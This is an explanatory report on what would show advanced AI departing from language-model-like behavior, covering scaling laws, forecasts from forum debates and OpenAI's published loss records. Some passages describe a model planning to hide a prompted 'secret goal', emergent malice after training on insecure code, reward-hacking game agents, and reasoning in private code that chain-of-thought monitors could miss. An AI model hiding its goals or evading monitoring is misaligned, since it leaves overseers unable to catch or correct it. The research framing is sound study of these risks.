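# Signs that advanced AI is departing from language-model-like behavior

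## What language-model-like behavior is and why alignment researchers watch for its end

A large language model is an AI system that learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large body of text, mostly written by people. These models run the leading chatbots and coding assistants. In November 2026, the newest included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as the newsletter writer Zvi noted in *AI #195*. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, mostly study such models and assume, often without saying so, that the AI systems that matter most will resemble them. That assumption could turn out to be wrong, and to notice in time, researchers need to know what the resemblance consists of and what observations would count against it.

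### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Developers first pretrain it by running an enormous collection of documents through it and having it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model, before any further training, is called a base model.

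Learning to predict the next word can make a model more intelligent than one might expect, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model*. If a document reads "What is 347 × 28?" and then starts a worked solution, a model needs the method of long multiplication to continue the text correctly. Continuing a story can also require understanding. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the opening of a story about a woman who asks an ex-colleague for a job reference, and the model continued it with the colleague secretly wanting the same job and writing her a lukewarm letter. That continuation depends on some representation of what each character wants and knows. Marks and colleagues call a character that a model has learned to simulate in this way a persona.

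A base model can serve as a crude assistant if someone formats the input as a dialogue and lets the model fill in the assistant's lines. Developers want something more reliable, so they add post-training. This consists largely of supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. The reward may come from human judgments of the answers or, for tasks with verifiable answers such as mathematics or code, from an automatic check. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describes a widely used version in which the model produces several complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same problem and a checker scores them. Training then reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

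Real training recipes are more complicated than this sequence. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the recipe for its reasoning model R1, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as a small round of fine-tuning on curated reasoning, a large round of RL, more fine-tuning on the best outputs of the RL-trained model, then RL again. Some developers insert a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, in controlled tests on synthetic reasoning problems, mid-training plus RL outperformed RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks, at equal compute. The blurred boundaries between stages matter because one of the properties below concerns how much of the training is text prediction, and outsiders cannot always tell where text prediction stops.

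Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and gave a line-by-line justification. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, identified two of them as poor fits, and answered with the coffee bean.

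### Five properties

A system is language-model-like if it has all five of the following properties. Each comes in degrees, so a system can have one more weakly than its predecessor did without having lost it.

Gains from scale are predictable. Developers can fit a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its compute, data or parameters, on small models and use it to estimate how a larger one will do before training it. In one of the founding studies that Wolfe reviews, error fell along a smooth curve across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Scaling laws predict error, but the abilities that come with a given error have been a surprise each time. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, matches successive levels of log-perplexity (a model's average next-token error on text held out of training) to fluent conversation in GPT-3.5, productive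 chains of thought in GPT-4 and, more recently, transformative skill in mathematics and cybersecurity. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would arrive at which level. A surprising new skill is therefore compatible with a predictable fall in error.

Language models are trained mostly to predict human text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of R1 that learned to reason through RL, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to a figure Wolfe quotes. It was an early reasoning model, and developers have steeply increased RL compute since. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 game-playing system, is at the opposite extreme. It learned chess by playing and saw no human games.

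Training a language model on one behavior also changes its behavior elsewhere, following patterns found in human writing. In the best-known demonstration, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and it then expressed a wish to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues argue that the training strengthens a malicious persona, because in human writing a person who slips security holes into someone's program is more often malicious than kind. Their account fits well with the finding that the wider malice does not appear when the training prompts ask for insecure code outright, even though the code itself hardly differs, since a person who writes bad code on request is only following instructions. In another experiment, training on archaic bird names led a model to state that the United States has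 38 states, as it did in the 19th century. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that in the open model OLMo-3, internal directions that control personality traits were already present within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and that later training changed their expression without erasing them. The study covered four traits in two open model families, so extending its findings to closed frontier models is a guess.

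Models reason in human language. The coffee-bean chain of thought is an ordinary example, since anyone who reads English can follow it and see where the model dropped candidate answers. It is unclear how secure this readability is. Marks and colleagues expect a chain of thought to stay readable if the model treats it as its assistant character's thoughts, but they are unsure that models do. Models may instead treat the text as a scratchpad for computation, which training could push toward any shorthand that raises the score.

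A language model's goals shift with context. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning so that it began with a worry about revealing "my secret goal of". The model completed the phrase with making paperclips, the stock aim of the runaway AI in thought experiments, and went on to plan how to hide it. The researchers think it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training had produced this goal. A few words of context were enough to produce a character that had it. Limited consistency is still possible. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, so any single persona may hold steady values even though the model can produce many personas. Language models have so far lacked strong coherence, in which a model's actions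 across all situations fit one stable set of goals.

### Why the properties matter to alignment researchers

Researchers develop and test their safety methods on models with these five properties, and a method can depend on one of them without anyone having documented the dependence. For example, developers can monitor a model's chain of thought to catch it planning to deceive them. If a later system reasoned in a private code, sometimes called neuralese, the same monitoring would still run but could miss the plan.

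Some also see language models as a lucky starting point for alignment. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist whom the AI news outlet Transformer interviewed for *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, argues that a model trained on a huge sample of human thought picks up an average of human values, which developers can then adjust toward honesty and helpfulness. A system that learns purely from reward doesn't start with those values. OpenAI's researchers saw this in the company's early days, when reinforcement learning agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of racing. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* lists further advantages: language models can talk long before they are capable enough to take over, they have absorbed human values by then, and people can ask them for help with alignment work.

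A language-model-like system can still be unsafe. Human writing contains spite and ambition as well as decency, and post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers, so the assistant may value things that nobody intended. Marks and colleagues expect the dangerous behavior of such systems to come from traits people already recognize, such as paranoia or resentment. Familiar dangers are easier to look for, and that familiarity is most of what researchers would lose if AI stopped behaving like a language model.

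### What counts as a departure

A departure is the loss of one or more of the five properties in frontier systems. Higher capability alone does not count, and neither does the existence of a non-frontier system without them. AlphaZero, for example, lacked most of the properties but was never a general-purpose frontier system. The definition also does not depend on architecture. A new network design trained in the old way might keep all five properties, while a familiar design could lose its readable reasoning through a change in training.

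| Property | What its loss would look like | What is easy to mistake for its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable gains from scale | Large runs land far from the error that smaller runs of the same recipe implied | An unexpected new skill at an expected level of error |
| Training mostly on human text | Most of what the system knows comes from its own trial and error | A bigger RL stage on top of a still bigger pretraining run |
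| Generalization along patterns in text | Narrow training changes behavior elsewhere in ways that no association in human writing explains | A strange result that human writing does explain, like the 38 states |
| Reasoning in human language | Intermediate steps that improve the answers and that no reader can follow | A rambling or repetitive chain of thought |
| Goals that shift with context | The system works toward the same end under every role and prompt | A consistent manner in ordinary conversation |

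Public discussion tends to treat a more capable model, a faster trend and a different kind of system as the same thing. Claude Opus 5.5 is a more capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it reports gains over Claude Opus 5 in coding, scientific reasoning and long professional tasks, and still describes it as a large language model. Those gains are unrelated to any of the five properties.

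A faster trend across a series of models does not by itself show a break with the old way of building AI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But their trend is measured over time, while a scaling law relates performance to compute. A developer that suddenly spends much more, or finds a better recipe, can speed up the trend even if every run lands exactly where its own scaling law predicts. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning.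 A change of method did lie behind this faster trend, since reasoning models get far more RL than their predecessors. But they still start from a base model and think in readable text, so the change weakened the second property only to some degree. Concluding that the property has gone would require evidence about the training itself.

The clearest candidate for a different kind of system is one that Ineffable Intelligence, a startup with no product yet, plans to build. The company intends its systems to learn from experience without imitating human data. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, raised over $1 billion for it in April 2026. If one of its systems reached the frontier, that would be a departure from language-model-like AI even if its benchmark scores followed the existing trend exactly.

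A model can score far above the trend on every benchmark and still behave like a language model, even if the press calls it a new kind of AI. Investigators with full access to such a model might find that its error matches the developer's scaling law, that the great majority of its training was text prediction, and that training it on bad code makes it malicious, as it does with earlier language models. They might also find that it reasons in plain English and that its goals change with the prompt. This model may be very dangerous, and its release may be a good reason to slow down, but it would not be a good reason for researchers to abandon their work on language models.

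A milder case came in November 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, introduced as the world's most powerful model. He found no meaningful difference between its published training summary and earlier ones. His alarm was about capability. He reported METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, though the estimate refers to a related internal model. He also objected to Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. The unchanged summary is only weak evidence that the five properties persist, since a developer can repeat the same general description while the proportions of different kinds of training change.

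### What makes an observation an indicator

An indicator is an observation that is more likely if an AI is departing from language-model-like behavior than if it is not. The larger the ratio of these two probabilities, the more the observation should change one's opinion. A record benchmark score is almost no evidence by itself, because one would expect it both from a system that has departed and from the next ordinary language model.

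Strange mistakes are weak evidence that an AI is departing from language-model-like behavior, though people often misread them as signs of an alien mind. Language models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and have miscounted the letters in "strawberry", but such mistakes are common in models that have all five properties. Marks and colleagues explain them by comparing the model to an author. An author who believes that water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too, and a model with a gap in its abilities will likewise produce an assistant with that gap. Rambling chains of thought are also weak evidence, because today's reasoning models already produce them. An unreadable passage would be much stronger evidence if the model's answers got worse whenever someone rewrote the passage in plain English, because the original would then contain information that the translation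 had lost.

The rule applies equally to reassuring observations. Researchers who look inside post-trained models keep finding representations that the models formed in pretraining, but this may be weaker evidence for the third property than it seems. Marks and colleagues point out that reused representations may be easier to interpret than ones a model learned from scratch in post-training. If so, current tools would find mostly reused representations even if many new ones had also formed.

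Indicators also differ in when they arrive. Early indicators appear while researchers still have time to change their plans, usually in the training process or in small experiments. Examples include training runs that stray from their scaling law and RL taking up most of a developer's compute. Late indicators appear in the behavior of finished systems, such as an agent that pursues the same aim through unrelated jobs for different users. Late indicators tend to be stronger evidence because fewer innocent explanations fit them, but by the time they appear the systems are already in use. Early indicators are more ambiguous, and most are visible only to developers. For example, Cotra and colleagues date the bend in OpenAI's loss record to February 2026, but outsiders could not see it until OpenAI published the figures that November.

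## Arguments and predictions on record about whether a departure will come

The early indicators are ambiguous and mostly out of public view, so much of what people believe about a coming departure is based on argument. A lot of that argument took place between 2023 and 2026 in essays and comment threads on LessWrong, an online forum for people who worry about AI. The usual question there was whether language models will "scale to AGI", meaning whether more compute and ordinary improvements will be enough for them to reach artificial general intelligence. AGI is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do. A system could reach AGI that way and still lose one of the five properties in the process, so a yes to that question does not rule out a departure.

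### Byrnes: an undiscovered learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, expects powerful AI to come from a learning method that nobody has found yet. He bases this on the human brain, where he thinks the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings and learns nearly everything from experience. The algorithm has to be simple enough for the genome to encode, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and computers. He argues that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, so they quickly reach the edge of existing human knowledge and have no clear way past it.

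Byrnes therefore expects language models to plateau, though he adds "who knows, I guess" and says he is less confident than well-known critics such as Yann LeCun. He expects researchers who experiment with small models and publish openly to find the better algorithm. He guesses that it could learn from scratch on something like one consumer graphics card and would go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability with little warning.

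If he is right, frontier models would show almost no sign of the departure beforehand. Their loss and benchmark scores could stay on trend, or flatten, until a system from elsewhere overtook them. Indicators that researchers look for in frontier systems would appear too late to be useful.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued against a sudden departure. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team, using less compute than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks before any larger group got there. New technologies usually work badly before they work well, and he expects the first powerful version of anything to need a lot of compute. He also pointed out that the sudden view implies almost nothing about investment before AGI, while the gradual view implied massive investment, which then happened.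 He counts this as roughly two-to-one evidence for the gradual view, which would hardly change the mind of someone already confident. He gave about a 10% chance to a more general kind of surprise, a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI can fully automate AI research.

In a comment, Greenblatt also put about 65% on language models having "basically scaled to AGI", or to full automation of AI research, if AGI arrives before 2035. He called the figure poorly considered and found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. His 65% includes systems that got extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks, as long as their training started from a language model. Such a system might no longer reason in readable text, or might have learned most of its skills by trial and error. The remaining 35% is therefore closer to a lower bound on the chance of a departure than an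 estimate of it.

Another commenter wanted an earlier deadline, 2030 or 2032, because by then the growth of compute must slow and easily available text will run short. If language models have not automated AI research by that time, he would take it as strong evidence that AI progress needs a new method. People on that side of the argument have offered few other dated conditions.

### Ruthenis: one limit on both ability and danger

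In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong writer, notes that the classic fear about AI concerns systems that, like people, can model the world, plan toward goals and hide their plans. Some researchers had argued that language models contain no such hidden planner and that ordinary training would never produce one, which they took as good news about AGI. Ruthenis agrees with them about language models but concludes that language models are not on the way to AGI. In his view, current models are both harmless and limited because they lack this kind of planning, so anyone who removes the limit will also make them unsafe.

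He describes how this could happen when a developer fixes a limitation with a minor-looking change to the architecture. Everyone still thinks of the result as a language model, and nobody notices that the reassuring findings no longer apply. If he is right, observers would see a jump in ability and the first real hidden planning at about the same time, after a change that the developers describe as small.

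Greenblatt replied that AIs no smarter than people could already transform the world if they were cheap and ran at 100 times human speed. He also thought that an agent might plan in readable text while being too weak to plan within a single forward pass, the run through the network that produces each token. He gave about a 15% chance to AIs that can automate research and still have this weakness. Such an AI would have the ability that worries Ruthenis without the hidden planning. Ruthenis conceded that his title was perhaps inaccurate and made a narrower claim instead, that an AGI need not have the limits of today's models. That claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that a departure is coming.

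### What would change their minds

When a critic pressed him, Ruthenis described the evidence that would count against his view. In his example, someone gives an AI a goal, such as writing a piece of analytical software. Partway through, the AI runs into a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. It recognizes the problem instead of inventing a fake solution, derives new theory, splits off sub-problems and solves them, and builds several layers of new concepts that all serve the original task. The software then works about as well as a human programmer's would. He would also need to see AIs do this often, in most fields, and without much tailoring by people.

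The critic compared this to asking whether a machine can write a symphony, since few living people could pass. Ruthenis agreed that the bar was high and said he had no lower one to offer. A less obvious condition on his list is that the AI must resemble current models and still have the safety he attributes to them. If an AI passed the test and also schemed against its developers, he would count that as confirmation. Evidence of capabilities therefore cannot refute him unless someone also shows that the system is still language-model-like.

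Cole Wyeth, another sceptic, said that a time horizon beyond 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind, and he bet money on his view. A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours. Zvi warned in *AI 157 Burn the Boats* that the figure was very noisy, and METR later lowered it to about 12. Wyeth conceded the bet and wrote that he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, though he allowed that he might be overreacting.

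A commenter on an earlier essay by Byrnes doubted that anyone could know today whether language models will fall short of AGI, though he did not think it unlikely that they would. He could not name a study that would settle the question. He thought scaling to about 10^29 operations, some 5,000 times GPT-4's training compute, might or might not produce something clunky that is just good enough to invent a better method within a year or two, and he saw no way to be confident before developers had tried it. Byrnes did not claim to have such a study either.

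### Scoring *A Bear Case*

Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (March 2025) is the most checkable statement of the sceptical view. Ruthenis gave its overall picture about an 80% chance of being right, and several commenters gave it 60% to 70%.

| Prediction in March 2025 | Events to late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger models will improve on benchmarks without getting much smarter in general | Ruthenis wrote in 2026 that larger models are better at nearly everything, including skills that are hard to measure | Failed |
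| AI will probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI, which runs it, declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026 | Right about the outcome, roughly nine months early |
| Agents will keep losing their way on long tasks | METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | Failed on METR's tasks |
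| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, many with computer-checkable proofs | Failed for mathematics |
| Rival views will have lost their plausibility by the end of 2025 | Wyeth moved toward them in early 2026 | Failed |
| Claims of tenfold gains in programmers' productivity are greatly overstated | METR estimated that AI speeds up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times | Held so far |
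| Gains from reinforcement learning will not spread far beyond tasks with easy checking | Models improved at the game Pokémon without known training on it, which Ruthenis attributes to similar training tasks | Unsettled |
| Breakthroughs will prove to be 80% hype, and mass layoffs might come and prove a mistake | Ruthenis gave no measure and no date | Too vague |
| Language models will be useful tools in the 2030s and will not become AGI; a different approach will probably arrive in that decade | | Not yet due |

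Ruthenis was also right that AI companies would go on investing heavily, but most of the people who disagreed with him expected the same.

Some of the failures in the table are less clear-cut than it suggests. Ruthenis's forecast for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 was about models with roughly 1,000 and 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, which he thought OpenAI might train by 2029. One commenter estimated that the larger one would need a $300 billion training system and would more plausibly appear in 2030. The GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI released in September 2026 cannot be that model, so his forecast about a model of that size is still open. He had also called benchmark jumps meaningless in advance and objected that METR's tasks were unrealistically clean, so his own later statement about larger models is better evidence against him than any score.

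Mathematics is the hardest case to judge. *A Bear Case* warned that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of the predictions might no longer hold. Ruthenis also doubted that faster proofs would lead to new paradigms, and in 2026 he called the AI results so far conceptually stale. Byrnes agreed, arguing that when the best mathematicians do great work, everyone else must build new concepts to follow it, whereas specialists could understand the AI proofs at once. They may be right, but nobody has said how to measure staleness, so this part of the forecast cannot be proved wrong.

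Overall, Ruthenis underestimated what language models would be able to do. That makes it less likely that developers will soon reach the limits of language models and have to look for a different method, but it is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning will gradually change the models they already have.

### Alexander: a new paradigm may not change the forecast

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument the sceptics' main point that AGI needs a new discovery. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he asks how large that discovery would have to be. He expects AGI to be a neural network, because the brain is one, and probably to use deep learning. The missing discovery would then be about as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind language models, or at most as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

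To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. That gives 9 more years for a discovery like the transformer and 16 for one like deep learning, and he puts the 25th percentiles at 3 and 5 years. These figures fit a common form of the rule, in which the chance of waiting more than *r* further years after *t* years is *t*/(*t* + *r*). Setting this to 75% gives *r* = *t*/3, which is 3 years for the transformer and a little over 5 for deep learning. He argues that even someone who is sure that language models are a dead end should therefore put a 25% chance on the next paradigm arriving within 3 to 5 years.

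The answer depends heavily on which past discovery one picks. Counting from the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early neural network also on Alexander's list, the 25th percentile would be about 20 years. A reply to Byrnes reached a slower estimate from the price of compute. Matching the computation a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 five years later, which would let many more people experiment at that scale. He thought such reasons by themselves justified at most about a 25% chance within ten years.

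Alexander's other argument does not depend on when a departure comes. He says that new paradigms have in the past let scaling continue after an old method stopped turning compute into results. If language models reach that point, he expects a few months of confusion while the leading developers try the ideas they already have. Progress would then resume where it stopped and at the same rate. On this view, benchmark trends would pause only briefly, if at all, and extrapolating today's trend would work even if the method changed.

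The claim about the rate is the weakest part. Reasoning models still start from a base model, but their arrival changed the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index. People who extrapolate from trends have recently underestimated the pace of progress. Before Opus 4.6 came out, Ajeya Cotra predicted that time horizons would not reach 24 hours until the end of 2026, and Zvi considered that forecast mostly outdated. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander relies on METR's time horizons for his timeline and names AI's effect on AI research as one of the biggest gaps in his model.

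### What "continuous" leaves open

Alexander's forecast could be exactly right about ability even if a new kind of system replaced the old one. Much of the confusion in these debates comes from the word "continuous", which people use for both performance and method. Byrnes was baffled when, as he recalled it, Greenblatt told him that the move from MuZero to language models counted as continuous. MuZero was a 2019 DeepMind system that learned games through reinforcement learning, and Byrnes considers it wildly different from a language model in ways that matter for alignment. Greenblatt disputed the paraphrase but agreed that a transition can be continuous in ability while the systems before and after it differ in important ways. He said the historical switch caused no large break in benchmark scores.

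Ruthenis and Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, had a similar exchange under *A Bear Case*. Ruthenis had argued that big advances come from other lines of research, as cars did not come from breeding better horses. Kwa answered that the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses. He added that on a plot of language models' loss over time, the transformer's arrival causes no jump and at most a change of slope, which he read as less than twofold. For a discovery in the 2030s to lead to catastrophe within a year, as Ruthenis expects, the slope would have to change about eightfold. Kwa gave even odds that the next big architectural innovation would change only the slope.

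They eventually agreed that a new technology often displaces an old one it didn't develop from, and Ruthenis guessed at why performance still looks smooth. A new method usually starts out promising in theory and bad in practice. People tinker with prototypes for years and adopt the method widely only once it is slightly better than the old one, so the switch appears as one more small step on a graph of the best available performance.

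This makes a departure hard to spot in benchmark trends. We would expect a smooth curve whether the old method kept improving steadily or a new method took over in the way Ruthenis describes, so smoothness is almost no evidence that AI is still language-model-like. A sharp bend is not much better as evidence of a departure, since a developer can produce one by spending more.

### Where measurement has to take over

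Argument has settled some of these disputes by showing that performance can improve smoothly even when the method changes, and that language models' lack of hidden planning does not prove that later systems will lack it. It has done much less to turn beliefs about the limits of language models into predictions. Byrnes said in 2026 that he found it hard to translate his theory into concrete claims about what language models will or won't ever do.

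One commenter proposed training a large model on data with everything about general relativity removed, giving it one textbook on the subject, and then asking it for research at the level of a competent graduate assistant. The commenter expects models built in the current way to fail. Outsiders can't run this experiment on a commercial model, because the material has to be removed before pretraining.

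Other disputes depend on quantities that developers already record or that researchers can test on smaller models. Greenblatt's 65% estimate doesn't specify how much of a future system's skill would come from text prediction and how much from reinforcement learning. Ruthenis's doubts about reinforcement learning depend on how far trained behavior spreads beyond the tasks used to train it. Researchers can also test whether agents plan in readable text. But no measurement of a frontier language model could show that Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm doesn't exist.

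## Training-loss records: has pretraining stopped following its old trend?

Developers record their models' error throughout pretraining, but for years they mostly kept these records private. In November 2026 OpenAI published some of its records, which appeared to show a sharp change in the pace of improvement. Loss records bear most directly on one of the five properties, predictable gains from scale.

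### What log-perplexity measures

A base model does not make a single guess about the next token. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Log-perplexity is the average of these losses over a text of *n* tokens that the model did not see in training:

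log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

If a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to three tokens in a row, the losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.03. Raising *e* to this power gives the perplexity, about 2.8. The AI company ZeroEntropy explains this as the model behaving, on average, as if it were guessing among 2.8 equally likely options.

Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model. ZeroEntropy puts strong modern models at 5 to 10 on varied text. Program code is more predictable because brackets must close and names repeat, so a good model's perplexity on code can be close to 2. A model with a low perplexity on code therefore isn't necessarily better than one with a higher perplexity on news articles.

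### The laws that link loss to compute

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power of training resources. With the best model size for each compute budget, loss was roughly proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%, and this improvement continued throughout their data.

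Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Scaling cannot push the loss below 1.69, because nobody can predict human text perfectly. That floor applies to Hoffmann and colleagues' web-text data, and code would have a lower one. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should enlarge the model and the data at about the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and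 about a fifth of the data.

The formula gives a loss of 1.94 at Chinchilla's size. Ten times the compute, split evenly between model and data, gives 1.86, and a hundred times gives 1.81. The gap between the loss and its floor shrinks roughly in proportion to *C*^−0.15.

A scaling law therefore belongs to a particular recipe, and researchers can find a better recipe with a different law. Chinchilla got more out of the same compute than the older advice allowed, and it was as much a language model as Gopher. Predictability depends on whether small runs of the new recipe can be used to forecast its large runs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a power law to runs that used thousands of times less compute than GPT-4 and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code.

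### What OpenAI published

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI's Pachocki on 22 November 2026, gives the log-perplexity of 13 base models the company has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all of them on the same held-out snapshot of company code, the Hindustan Times reported. Private code has an advantage over public tests because public tests often appear in training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI relied on its internal code for the same reason in an earlier project and kept that code out of the training data.

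| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI connects with this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: productive use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that began to solve open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects but cannot name |

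The perplexities in the table are calculated on the assumption that losses use natural logarithms, the usual convention in training software. A chart in OpenAI's GPT-4 report supports this. It shows GPT-4's loss on company code at a little over 1 bit per word, and a loss of 0.91 in natural units is 1.31 bits. If 0.91 were already in bits, it would be below the charted value. The test sets may differ, so this is only a rough check.

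Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's intelligence, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning bring out what is already there. If he is right, log-perplexity tracks the most important quantity in AI development. He proposes it as one basis for common limits on that development. He also lists four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces.

Training and test data vary between developers, so their perplexity figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, notably chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity, and progress will seem to slow as models approach it, even though each small gain may then mean a larger step in ability.

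The unknown floor makes it hard to tell how much progress a given fall in loss represents. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 is an example, assuming that the distance to the floor shrinks in proportion to *C*^−0.15, as in Hoffmann's data. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.50, the distance fell from 0.41 to 0.26, which takes about 21 times as much effective compute (physical computation multiplied by any efficiency gains from better methods). If the floor is 0.65, the distance fell from 0.26 to 0.11, which takes about 310 times as much.

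Pachocki also concedes that loss on code is a bad guide to how capable GPT-2, GPT-3 and other early models were overall, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The record may have a similar problem today if developers train their models more heavily on code than they used to.

### METR's two-segment fit

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra and colleagues published an analysis that plotted log-perplexity against each model's release date and fitted two straight lines meeting at a breakpoint in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had also plotted. Zvi points out that this model shows a further gap beyond GPT-6.2, so the fit does not depend on the most extreme point.

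At the new rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the window the company is watching, in a little over five months. At the old rate, the same drop would take more than three years.

The decline in loss before 2026 looks steady partly because the trend is drawn as a straight line. The line drops by 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026, but GPT-4 alone improved on GPT-3.5 by about 0.08, so the actual history was closer to one big step followed by a long plateau. Zvi notes that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and had a loss not much lower. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, which reached about the same loss as GPT-5.5 did in 2026.

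The "seven times faster" figure is relative to that plateau, when OpenAI's progress came mostly from post-training. If the company had kept enlarging its pretraining runs after GPT-4, the earlier slope would probably have been steeper and the bend smaller. The fit also estimates two slopes, a starting level and a breakpoint from at most 13 models, so the exact month and ratio are less reliable than the fact that the loss began to fall much faster. Using release dates adds some error too, because a company's trend will steepen if it shortens the wait between training and release, even if its training doesn't change.

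### A bend over time and a break in the law

The trend in training loss over time can bend while the scaling law behind it stays the same. Suppose a hypothetical developer's loss always equals 0.5 + 0.4 × *C*^−0.15, where *C* is compute relative to its first model. The first model has a loss of 0.900. A year later the developer uses 1.4 times as much compute, and the loss falls by 0.020 to 0.880. In the third year it uses 20 times as much compute as in the second, and the loss falls by 0.138 to 0.743. The second yearly improvement is seven times as large as the first, although all three losses fit the same formula exactly.

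Now suppose that a second developer had the same losses in the same years but used much less compute for its third model.

| | Compute of the third model | Loss the law predicts | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 28 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| Developer B | 5 | 0.814 | 0.743 |

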